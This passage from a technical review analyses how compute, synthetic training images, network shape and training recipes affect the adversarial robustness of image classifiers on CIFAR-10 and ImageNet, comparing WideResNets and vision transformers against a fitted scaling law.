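| WideResNets, CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16, 70.69% | WRN-94-16, 73.71% | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 6.9 times | 3.6 points |
| ViTs, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2, 71.31% | ViT-L/2, 74.97% | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 18 times | 2.9 points |
| ViTs, ImageNet-1K only | ViT-B/16, 53.0% | ViT-H/14, 54.8% | PGD-20, 4/255 | 11 times | 1.7 points |
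| ViTs, ImageNet-1K plus web images | ViT-B/16, 53.0% | ViT-H/14, 68.2% | PGD-20, 4/255 | 53 times | 8.8 points |

In the bottom row, the first run used only ImageNet-1K, while the second was pre-trained on web images. Each row compares two single runs, so the decimal places are not very reliable.

The two CIFAR-10 rows are effectively equal. WRN-70-16 was too large for its data, which inflates the first row's gain. The gain is about 2.5 points when measured from WRN-82-8, which used the same compute more efficiently. The WideResNet law predicts 3.0 points per tenfold compute over this range, and about the same over the range of the ViT runs. So on CIFAR-10, changing the architecture had no visible effect on the return from compute.

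Extra compute adds less robustness as networks improve. With the best split between network and data, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the loss above the floor. Starting from $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, the law predicts gains of 3.9, 3.0 and 2.3 points from three successive tenfold increases. These shrinking gains help explain why Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs.

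The figure for ImageNet-1K alone averages a gain of 3.8 points per tenfold compute from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 and no gain from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14. Other networks trained only on ImageNet-1K gained more. Wang, Li and colleagues list results from another group, which trained base and large versions of Swin and ConvNeXt on full-size images with three attack steps. With roughly twice the compute, the large versions scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher under AutoAttack. That works out to around 10 points per tenfold compute, although extrapolating from such a short range magnifies any error. More compute can therefore still improve robustness a lot on ImageNet-1K, at least until the network becomes too large for the dataset.

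### Why the gain with web images is so large

A gain of nearly 9 points is about three times the gain on CIFAR-10. The choice of test attack doesn't explain the difference. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 used about 16 times as much compute as the Swin-L that set the previous record, with a gain under AutoAttack of 9.5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Much of the difference could come from the low starting point. The WideResNet law predicts larger gains for weaker networks because they have more loss left to remove. For a network starting at 53% robust accuracy, it predicts a gain of 7.3 points from the first tenfold increase in compute and 11.4 points from the full 53-fold increase. AdvXL gained 15.2 points. The law therefore predicts about three quarters of AdvXL's gain without assuming any effect specific to ImageNet or transformers, though the comparison is rough because ImageNet has its own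 loss floor and its own relation between loss and accuracy.

A low starting point isn't enough, since the runs on ImageNet-1K alone also started at 53.0% and stopped improving below 56%. The web runs had new images to train on. Even ImageNet-21K, which is much smaller than the web collections, raised the score of ViT-H/14 by 5.7 points over ImageNet-1K with only 10% to 40% more compute. Pre-training in that run also processed more images in total, at a smaller size, but the gain most likely came from having more distinct images.

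New synthetic images had a similar effect on WideResNets, which are convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the 2023 record network's lead over the earlier published WRN-70-16 equals 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a return of this size requires neither ImageNet nor a transformer. Part of that gain came from better image quality, and part of AdvXL's may likewise come from differences between its web collections.

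Synthetic images may also serve as the new training images on ImageNet. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet-1K, which they attribute to synthetic data and larger networks. This appears to be the highest published score for ImageNet, above the 71.0% of AdvXL's ViT-g/14.

The architecture probably accounts for some of the gain. The ViTs gained 7.4 points per tenfold increase in compute between the base model on ImageNet-1K and the large model with LAION-400M. ConvNeXt gained roughly 4, if its parameters and training schedule are a fair guide to its compute. The ViTs' gain was nearly twice as large, but it comes from single runs with a training recipe designed for ViTs.

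AdvXL's two final models can be compared from a starting point close to CIFAR-10's. Going from ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14 adds about 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, but given sampling error, the true figure could be as low as 3, the same as on CIFAR-10, or as high as 9. The extra compute went only into the network, so using some of it elsewhere might have gained more. Once ImageNet transformers reach about 70%, the evidence no longer clearly shows a difference between their gains from extra compute and those of WideResNets on CIFAR-10.

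## Synthetic training images and their quality

On both datasets, extra compute improved robustness most when it came with new training images. On CIFAR-10, almost all of those images are synthetic, and the scaling law includes terms for their quality. Whether these terms are meaningful on ImageNet depends on why synthetic images help and on what FID measures.

### Why 50,000 photographs are too few

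Adversarially trained networks can become less robust to attacks on test images if they train for too long, a problem called robust overfitting. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10's real photographs for 400 epochs, its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 54.4% after 91 epochs to 45.3% by the end, even though its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. The usual remedy is to keep the network from its best epoch, but then any further training is wasted.

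The most common explanation is a shortage of data. A large network can learn to resist attacks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images without becoming robust on others. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites a theoretical result that the number of examples needed grows as a polynomial in the number of input values. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 photographs per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. ImageNet therefore still needs extra data, even though it has more images in total.

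Wang and colleagues varied the number of distinct synthetic images but always trained for 20 million images, counting repeats, and 70% of those were synthetic.

| Different synthetic images | Average uses of each | AutoAttack accuracy, best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
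| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

With a million synthetic images, robust overfitting disappeared. Increasing the pool from one million to 50 million images added only one more point, whereas training six times as long on a pool of 20 million added 3.5 points. A WideResNet can therefore reuse each synthetic image about 14 times with little loss of robustness, at least in a run of this length. The ViTs on CIFAR-10 reused their synthetic images up to about eight times, so this result makes it more reasonable to compare them with a scaling law fitted to new images.

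### From blurred averages to diffusion models

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) was an early study to train on images from a diffusion model, DDPM, labelled by an ordinary classifier. Gowal and colleagues then compared DDPM with four other sources. The crudest was a Gaussian distribution fitted to the pixels of each class, which produces coloured blurs. They trained a WRN-28-10 on a million images from each source, mixed with real photographs in the proportion that worked best for that source.

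| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian blurs | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.7% |

Even the blurs helped slightly. With 100 million DDPM images, a WRN-70-16 reached 66.1%, nine points above the best result without extra data.

In 2023 Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, the diffusion model used for most of the scaling-law runs, and kept almost the same recipe. Robust accuracy rose to 70.7% for the same network trained for the same number of epochs. For the smaller WRN-28-10, a million EDM images and 400 epochs gave the same robust accuracy as 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. This result led Bartoldson and colleagues to include image quality in their scaling law.

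### How poor images change the law's predictions

In the WideResNet formula, a higher FID raises the loss floor and makes additional images less useful. For a WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million images, replacing DG images (FID 1.65) with 7-step EDM images (FID 6.79) lowers the predicted accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%. A gap remains even with unlimited parameters and images, where the formula predicts about 84% accuracy with the DG images and 76% with the 7-step images.

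The best network size for a given compute budget also depends on FID:

$$N^* \propto (1+\mathrm{FID})^{-\zeta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx (1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.6}$$

With 7-step images, the best network has 1.9 times as many parameters as with DG images and trains on about half as many images.

Theory gives a reason to expect a floor that depends on image quality. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier trained only on synthetic images. Its robustness on real images is at least that on the training images minus two penalties. One comes from having a limited number of synthetic images and shrinks as that number grows. The other comes from the difference between synthetic and real images, and more images of the same kind don't reduce it. Sehwag and colleagues proved that this second penalty is at most the conditional Wasserstein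 distance, which is roughly how far the synthetic images of each class would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match the real one.

The two penalties resemble the data term and the floor in the scaling law. Sehwag and colleagues measured robustness as the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, so their theorem can't give values for the law's exponents. But the theorem holds for any classifier, so a quality-dependent floor is plausible for vision transformers too.

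The formula also assumes that poor images raise the loss by the same amount for networks of every size. Gowal and colleagues found evidence against this. They trained networks on 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images, which stood in for real data. As that 1% covered more classes, WRN-70-16 improved much more than the small ResNet-18, and led by 17 points once all ten classes were present. They concluded that image quality matters less for larger networks, provided the training images cover every kind of image the network will be given. If so, the law may overstate how much poor images would hurt a very large transformer.

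### How much of the mix should be synthetic

Wu and colleagues trained the transformer ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with different mixes of real images and synthetic ones from a pool of 50 million EDM images.

| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

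(Under AutoAttack, the harder test, the same network scored 71.3% after twice as much training.)

Wang and colleagues settled on a share of 80% synthetic images for WideResNets. For ViT-B/2, raising the share from 80% to 90% gained 0.25 points, or 25 test images, in single runs. Wu and colleagues take the higher share as support for the view that transformers need more data, but the gain is too small to show that. Wang and colleagues also found that the best share for a WideResNet rose from 70% to 80% when the pool grew from one million to five million images, though they reported only those two shares for five million. A pool of 50 million might favour 90% for a WideResNet as well.

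The transformer's 17-point gain from synthetic images is similar to a WideResNet's. At the last epoch, WRN-28-10 gained 19 points under PGD-40 from 50 million synthetic images. The mixing test shows that ViT-B/2, like a WideResNet, can do almost entirely without real photographs. This supports using the law, whose runs contained no real images, as a reference for transformers on CIFAR-10.

### Synthetic images on ImageNet

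Early gains on ImageNet were modest. Gowal and colleagues added five million diffusion-generated images to the training data of a ResNet-152, with real photographs making up 80% of the mix. After 200 epochs, robust accuracy rose from 44.4% to 45.3%. The smaller ResNet-50 gained only 0.2 points, which fits their view that larger networks make better use of imperfect images.

Huang and colleagues got larger gains in 2026 by generating four million images with a newer diffusion model, LightningDiT. They adversarially trained a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-B for 100 epochs, using three attack steps and the TRADES loss. Both models started from DINOv3 weights, which were learned without labels from a very large image collection.

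They also tested the extra loss term from their CIFAR-10 runs, a method they call diffusion representation alignment. While learning to remove noise, a diffusion model develops internal features that describe an image's content. Huang and colleagues add slight noise to a training image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record these features. The classifier receives the attacked version of the same image. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's feature space, and the training loss becomes

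$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}),\, h_{\text{diffusion}}\big)$$

where $g$ is the extra network, the cosine measures how similar the two sets of features are, and $\lambda$ is 1.2. This rewards the classifier for describing the attacked image much as the diffusion model describes the unattacked one. The finished classifier needs neither the diffusion model nor the extra network.

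| Training on ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, AutoAttack | ViT-B/16, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Real images and alignment | 51.8% | 53.0% |
| Real and synthetic images | 54.3% | 54.9% |
| Real and synthetic images, with alignment | 56.4% | 55.5% |

These are averages over three runs, with a spread of less than half a point, so synthetic images clearly raise robustness on ImageNet for both architectures. ConvNeXt-B gained 4.9 points and ViT-B/16 gained 3.3, and with both additions ConvNeXt-B overtook the transformer. In AdvXL, which used web images, ConvNeXt instead fell behind as scale grew. The synthetic-image result is another reason to doubt that transformers always gain more from extra data.

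These results are hard to place on a scaling curve because both networks started from DINOv3 weights. $D$ does not count the photographs used in that pretraining, which far outnumber those in ImageNet. A network without the pretraining might gain more from synthetic images because it has more to learn, or less because it makes poorer use of them.

A generator can also add information from photographs that the classifier never sees. Wang and colleagues found this on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 small images. EDM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 21.6% to 23.4% when the generator was trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, and to 31.3% when it was trained on all of ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues had reached 26.7% with an older diffusion model that was also trained on ImageNet. Better generators therefore seem to help beyond CIFAR-10, but the generator's training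 data can matter just as much.

Synthetic images may not replace real ones on ImageNet as they can on CIFAR-10. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam et al., 2024) compared ImageNet classifiers trained without adversarial examples. Under PGD with a budget of only 1/255, a ViT-B trained on real photographs kept 27% of its clean accuracy, while one trained on images from a text-to-image model kept 10%. A mixture of real and synthetic images worked best. Adversarial training might remove this weakness, but these results are a reason not to assume that the CIFAR-10 mix will suit ImageNet.

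### Does FID measure what matters?

Within a single generator, FID predicts robustness well. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of EDM sampling steps, robust accuracy rose from about 57% at an FID of 35.5 to 63.4% at an FID of 1.82. Beyond 20 steps, FID got slightly worse and so did robustness.

FID is less reliable for comparing different generators. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but its images gave 2.5 points less robustness. To find out why, Gowal and colleagues identified each generated image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. An ideal generator would split these neighbours evenly among the three sets. DDPM came closer to this than StyleGAN2, whose images also lay slightly nearer to the training set, a sign of mild memorisation.

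Sehwag and colleagues argue that FID fails to predict how well robustness transfers to real images, and they propose an alternative called ARC. It uses a second network, a discriminator, that tries to tell synthetic images from real ones while an attacker perturbs both. Without an attacker this is too easy to be informative, since even a four-layer network gets almost every image right. As the budget $\varepsilon$ grows, the best possible accuracy $R(\varepsilon)$ falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner when the two kinds of image are closer together. ARC is the area above 50%:

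$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \Big(R(\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\, d\varepsilon$$

A smaller area means that smaller changes can make synthetic images pass for real ones. ARC is directly linked to the theorem on transferred robustness, because four times its value is a lower bound on the conditional Wasserstein distance. FID has no such link, since it compares averages and correlations of features from a standard image classifier.

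FID also doesn't measure whether labels are correct. In one test, when Gowal and colleagues labelled the same kind of DDPM images with a classifier that was 74% accurate instead of 96%, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 fell from 60.7% to 58.2%. EDM can generate either images of a requested class or images that a classifier must label afterwards. Wang and colleagues got 62.8% robust accuracy with requested classes at an FID of 2.48, but 62.5% with labels added afterwards, despite a better FID of 1.96.

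The switch from DDPM to EDM roughly tests the law. Under the law, the change in FID alone should add about 2 points for WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million images, but the measured gain was 4.6. Better labels probably account for some of the rest. In tests on the smaller WRN-28-10, generating each image for a specified class added 0.9 points, and label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less confident answers, added 0.5.

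Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason synthetic images help. They counted how many independent directions in a network's features were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Synthetic data reduced this number from 14 to 11 for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. They connect this with an earlier finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, which may help a network learn simpler features.

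But how easy the images are to classify can't alone be the explanation. A network that Gowal and colleagues trained only on BigGAN images reached about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but 43% on real ones. When trained instead on DDPM images, which were harder to classify, it reached 58% on real ones. Huang and colleagues present their suggestion as a direction for future work and did not vary image quality to test it.

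Alignment's success is better evidence that FID leaves something out. Alignment raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points without changing the network, the number of images or their quality. Under the WideResNet law, a gain of that size would take about 1.7 times as much compute, while alignment added about 4% to the training time. Substituting features from DINOv3 or either of two other pre-trained networks made ImageNet training collapse within a few epochs.

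These findings are compatible with the law's good fit, because the image sources used to derive it were closely related and FID was a reliable measure in that range. There is much less reason to trust the law for a new kind of generator or a different way of labelling images.

### Web photographs have no obvious FID

The quality terms are even harder to apply when the extra ImageNet data are real photographs, as in AdvXL. A web collection could have a high FID relative to ImageNet because it shows different subjects, even if every photograph is sharp. Crude pictures of the right objects could have the same FID, but the two sets would not necessarily affect robustness equally. FID also doesn't measure how accurate the captions of web images are.

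AdvXL's results show that a fit using FID as its quality variable could wrongly imply that worse images improve robustness. ImageNet's own training photographs have an FID of zero when compared with themselves, yet ViT-H/14 reached only 55% with them and 68% after pre-training on web images. The error would come from repetition. In the WideResNet law, an FID of zero describes an endless supply of new, perfect images, but the ImageNet-1K runs used each photograph 200 times. The final training on ImageNet probably also corrected part of the mismatch between the web images and ImageNet.

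An ImageNet version of the law would need separate measures of how realistic the synthetic images are, how closely their subjects match ImageNet's, how accurate their labels are and how often the network reuses them. No study appears to have trained the same ImageNet network on equal numbers of synthetic images at several FIDs, which is how the CIFAR-10 law got its quality terms. The two ImageNet studies with diffusion images each report only one generator and one number of images, so they show that synthetic data helps but not how the gain depends on its quality.

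## Rules about network shape and training settings

A scaling law describes networks that are enlarged in one way and trained with one recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted theirs to WideResNets with SiLU activations, all trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a TRADES weight of 5 and label smoothing of 0.1. Repeating the study with vision transformers on ImageNet requires reconsidering most of these choices, and each change can change the fitted curve.

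The general rules have held up better under such changes than the specific numbers. Larger networks are usually more robust in every network family researchers have tried. The best depth-to-width ratio, optimiser and amount of augmentation depend on the network and the other settings.

### Depth against width

The WideResNet law includes a network's parameter count but not how those parameters are arranged. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared two WideResNets, WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, which have about 147 and 146 million parameters and took about five hours each to train. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points more robust when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points more robust with 500,000 extra photographs. Under the law, gaining that much from size alone would take 1.7 to 2.2 times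 as many parameters.

Early evidence for deep networks on ImageNet comes from *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019), which adversarially trained residual networks with up to 638 layers. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same change in ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Robustness was still rising at 638 layers. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 but had to make the network predict one randomly chosen class, so the scores aren't comparable with RobustBench's. Because the paper varied only depth, its results show that larger networks help on ImageNet, but not that depth is a better use of parameters than width.

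In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues studied more than 1,200 networks to find the best shape at a fixed amount of compute. They measured depth as the number of residual blocks in all three stages, and width as the sum of the three stages' width multipliers. On CIFAR-10, robustness peaked when depth was about 70% of the sum of depth and width, and fell quickly above that. WRN-28-10 is at 29% and WRN-70-16 at 41%, so both are too wide for their depth by this measure. The best networks also had fewer blocks and filters in the last stage, which holds about three quarters of a WideResNet's parameters. Reshaping WideResNets in these ways added about two points of robust accuracy with about half the parameters.

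This makes the law's exponent for $N$ harder to interpret. The eight networks used to fit it have depth shares from 25% to 76%, with no steady trend as size increases. WRN-82-4, with 20 million parameters, has the largest share, and the next larger network, WRN-28-12, has the smallest. Part of the exponent may therefore reflect shape. Shape might also help explain why WRN-82-8, with a depth share of 62%, beat WRN-70-16 by more than the law predicted.

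### Why the rule doesn't translate to transformers

A WideResNet's width multiplier is relative to a thin reference network with 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three stages. A ViT has the same width in every layer and no standard reference network, so the choice of unit is arbitrary. ViT-B has 12 layers of width 768, which its attention layers split into 12 heads of 64 values each. Measured in heads, its width is 12, and depth makes up half of the combined total. Measured in units of 16, as in a WideResNet's first stage, its width is 48, and depth makes up only 20%. The advice to aim for 70% therefore depends on the unit, and the advice about the last stage doesn't apply because a ViT has no stages. Depth also matters for a different reason in a convolutional network, which needs many layers to relate distant parts of an image, while self-attention needs only one.

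The standard ViTs also vary in both depth and width. ViT-S and ViT-B both have 12 layers, but ViT-B is twice as wide. ViT-L has twice as many layers as ViT-B and is a third wider. A scaling law fitted to these sizes might have a different exponent from one fitted to ViTs that grow only in depth. No study appears to have compared deep and wide ViTs at equal compute under adversarial training.

### What goes inside a block

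Huang, Lu and colleagues also redesigned the residual block, the unit that a WideResNet repeats. They started from a network the size of WRN-70-16 and kept its compute almost constant.

| Block | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet block | 56.8% |
| Bottleneck block, which narrows the features before the main convolution | 57.5% |
| With the convolution split into parallel groups | 57.5% |
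| With the groups also feeding into one another | 59.5% |
| With a rescaling of each feature channel | 60.5% |

The last addition, squeeze-and-excitation, is common in ordinary image classifiers, but its usual form lowered robustness by about half a point, so even a well-established design rule can fail under attack. It helped only after Huang, Lu and colleagues added a shortcut around it.

They then combined the new block with the new proportions. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.4% at the compute of WRN-28-10, and from 52.8% to 56.3% at the compute of WRN-70-16. The redesign therefore mainly raises accuracy across the whole range of compute. It may also make accuracy rise faster with compute, since the new networks gained 1.9 points from the smallest to the largest and the WideResNets gained 1.1, but the difference is small. All these networks were trained only on CIFAR-10's own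 images, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

The choice of activation function is less settled. Gowal, Qin and colleagues found that SiLU, a smooth function, beat the usual ReLU by 0.8 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, but other smooth functions gave no consistent gain. Huang, Lu and colleagues saw a benefit from SiLU only with a more advanced training recipe, and the benefit depended on weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small.

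### A convolutional stem on ImageNet

The most informative tests of design on ImageNet concern the first layer, or stem. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used small convolutions in place of the layer that cuts an image into patches. For a ViT with 16-pixel patches, the new stem has four convolutional layers, each halving the image's height and width. A 224-pixel image still becomes a 14×14 grid of 196 tokens, but neighbouring tokens now draw on overlapping parts of the image. In ViT-S, this adds 3% to the parameters and 8% to the compute of a forward pass.

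They trained ViT-S and the convolutional ConvNeXt-T with both kinds of stem and improved the recipe one step at a time. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Training recipe | ViT-S, patches | ViT-S, new stem | ConvNeXt-T, patches | ConvNeXt-T, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 31.8% | 34.4% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| Starting from an ordinary ImageNet classifier | 39.1% | 44.3% | 41.6% | 42.2% |
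| With heavy augmentation as well | 39.2% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| With 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.5% |

The new stem added 2.6 to 5.2 points for ViT-S but at most one point for ConvNeXt-T, whose original patches are only 4 pixels wide.

Both networks gained much more against attacks that training had not included. An ℓ2 attack limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to the image, and an ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes. With the full recipe, the stem raised ViT-S from 37.5% to 50.4% under ℓ2 attack and from 15.1% to 26.7% under ℓ1. ConvNeXt-T rose from 38.0% to 48.4% under ℓ2 and from 14.9% to 24.5% under ℓ1. Singh, Croce and Hein leave the reason for these gains as an open question. However, the stem slightly lowered ℓ1 robustness in the larger ViT-M and ViT-B.

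A third network helps separate the effects of attention and layout. It has 16-pixel patches and identical blocks throughout, like a ViT, but uses convolutions instead of attention. With the full recipe and no new stem, it reached 44.2%, almost the same as ViT-S. ConvNeXt-T, which shrinks the image in stages, was more than four points ahead of both with similar compute. Much of ConvNeXt's lead at this size therefore seems to come from its staged layout and somewhat larger parameter count. With the new stem, however, ViT-S was 2.2 points ahead of its convolutional counterpart.

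The stem's effect also varies with network size, which matters for a scaling law. The scores below are for networks trained for 50 epochs with heavy augmentation.

| Network | Patches | New stem | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.2% | 44.0% | 4.8 points |
| ViT-M | 47.2% | 48.8% | 1.6 points |
| ViT-B | 50.0% | 52.6% | 2.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.5% | 47.5% | 1.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-S | 52.3% | 52.4% | 0.1 points |
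| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3% | 54.4% | 0.0 points |

Going from ViT-S to ViT-B adds 10.8 points with patches and 8.6 with the new stem. A researcher who measured only the patch models would conclude that ViTs benefit more from size, although the new-stem models are better at every size. These are mostly single runs, but they show how a change of less than 4% in the parameters could alter the slope of a fitted curve.

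### Optimiser, β and label smoothing

Wu and colleagues tested how well the WideResNet training recipe suits a ViT on CIFAR-10. The largest difference was in the optimiser. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Lion uses only the sign of a smoothed gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount.

| Network | SGD, AutoAttack | Lion, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.42% |
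| ViT-B/2 | no score | 71.31% |

With SGD, ViT-B/2 reached only 75% clean accuracy, and Wu and colleagues give no robust accuracy for it. WRN-28-10 did equally well with either optimiser, so Lion alone does not explain the ViTs' lead. When they trained the WideResNet using Lion with the ViT's settings, training was unstable until they halved the learning rate and doubled the weight decay.

Mo and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about SGD. Their best SGD run gave ViT-B 49.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.8% for the best run with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. But they started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet and clipped the gradients, scaling them down whenever their overall size exceeded a limit. Without clipping, the gradients exploded and the network's accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues took their SGD learning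 rate from the WideResNet recipe and don't mention clipping. Their failed run therefore shows only that the WideResNet's SGD settings don't transfer to a ViT.

The other two settings matter less. Wu and colleagues tried TRADES weights from 2 to 6 on ViT-B/2, and robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. The best weight was 3, while earlier work had found 5 best for WideResNets. On the ViT, 3 beat 5 by only 0.33 points with one run each, which is weak evidence that the optimum differs. Clean accuracy changed more, from 93.4% at a weight of 5 to 94.4% at 3. The weight also sets the scale of the loss, so placing a ViT on the WideResNet loss curve would require computing its test loss with a weight of 5.

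Label smoothing of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to 0.91, and smoothing of 0.4 lowers it to 0.64. Earlier studies had found that values of 0.3 to 0.4 harm WideResNets, but ViT-B/2 stayed within 0.2 points of its best score at every value from 0.1 to 0.4. Turning smoothing off lowered its score by about half a point. On ImageNet, Singh, Croce and Hein found almost no difference between 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for either ViT-S or ConvNeXt-T.

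### Conflicting advice on augmentation and starting weights

Ordinary ViT training relies on heavy augmentation. MixUp blends two images, CutMix pastes part of one into another, RandAugment applies random distortions, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle. Studies have found conflicting results on whether any of these augmentations help in adversarial training.

| Study | Starting weights | Advice on augmentation |
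|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette | Ordinary ImageNet training | Use CutMix and MixUp, avoid RandAugment |
| *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, ImageNet | Random | Use only crops, flips and colour changes |
| Singh, Croce and Hein, ImageNet | Ordinary ImageNet training | Use all four heavy methods |

Differences in starting weights explain much of the conflict, most clearly for ConvNeXt-T. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, training it from random weights collapsed with heavy augmentation but reached 44.4% robust accuracy with light augmentation. Singh, Croce and Hein also failed to train it from random weights with heavy augmentation, but when they started from an ordinary classifier, the same augmentation raised robustness by 4.9 points.

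For ViT-S the advice remains uncertain. Heavy augmentation raised its score by 0.1 points with patches and lowered it by 0.3 with the new stem. Singh, Croce and Hein suggest that such networks need longer training to benefit, but all their 300-epoch runs used heavy augmentation, so there is no comparison with light augmentation at that length.

The best weight decay depends on these choices. The light recipe works best with a decay of 0.5, ten times the usual value for ViTs. In Singh, Croce and Hein's recipe, the same value lowered ViT-S with the new stem from 44.0% to 37.2%, and ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5%. Both recipes used AdamW. Heavy augmentation and strong weight decay both limit how closely a network fits its training data, and combining them may limit it too much.

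Starting adversarial training from an ordinary classifier helped both architectures on ImageNet, by 7.3 to 9.9 points for ViT-S and about 4.5 for ConvNeXt-T. Singh, Croce and Hein found no further benefit from using weights trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which changed results by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. Mo and colleagues had found much the same on CIFAR-10. The starting weights seem to help mainly by making adversarial training easier to begin. AdvXL gained far more from extra images, but it used adversarially perturbed versions of them during pre-training.

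Good initial weights may matter less when training images are plentiful. Wu and colleagues trained their ViTs on CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic images and describe no pre-training.

### Mistaking a poor recipe for a scaling difference

A poor training recipe can make an architecture seem less robust than it is. With the usual ViT recipe, the transformer XCiT-S12 reached 28.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 35.5% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. A lighter recipe raised XCiT-S12 to 41.8% without changing the network. Almost three quarters of the gain came from removing heavy augmentation, and most of the rest came from stronger weight decay.

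If a recipe were equally bad for networks of every size, it would shift the curve and leave the exponent alone. The danger for a scaling study is a recipe that suits some sizes better than others. Take the WideResNet formula's network term, $6.69/N^{0.24}$, for networks the size of ViT-S and ViT-B:

| | 22M parameters | 87M parameters | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both well tuned | 0.116 | 0.083 | 0.24 |
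| Larger network's loss 0.01 too high | 0.116 | 0.093 | 0.16 |

A slightly wrong learning rate might add 0.01 to the loss, which lowers accuracy by about 0.75 points. That small increase cuts the apparent exponent by a third, even if we know the rest of the formula exactly, so the recommended network size would grow as the 0.59 power of compute instead of the 0.49. Studying many sizes would reduce the effect of one bad run, but it wouldn't reduce the effect of a training recipe that gets steadily worse as networks grow.

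With a one-step training attack, XCiT's robust accuracy rose from 41.8% for the small version to 45.2% for the medium one, then fell for the large one, which needed a two-step attack to do better. A researcher who used only the one-step attack would conclude that XCiT stops benefiting from size at about 50 million parameters.

The ViT results on CIFAR-10 may have a milder form of the same problem. Wu and colleagues tested their settings on ViT-B/2 and then used them for ViT-L/2, which has more than three times as many parameters. With the same amount of data, the larger network gained less than the WideResNet formula predicts. The reused settings may be the reason, or transformers may benefit less from size than WideResNets do.

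## Whether the predicted 90% limit applies to ImageNet

The WideResNet law predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited parameters and perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to attacks that change an image so that people no longer see the object named in its label.

Applying this limit to ImageNet assumes that the fitted constant $E$ is a real limit, that such altered images cause it, and that they have the same effect on ImageNet. All three assumptions are doubtful. ImageNet probably has some limit below 100%, but nobody appears to have measured it, and there is little reason to expect it to be 90%.

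### From a loss of 0.48 to an accuracy of 90%

Unlimited scale and perfect images leave only the irreducible error $E = 0.48$, which the fitted line between loss and accuracy converts to

$$1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.48 \approx 0.898$$
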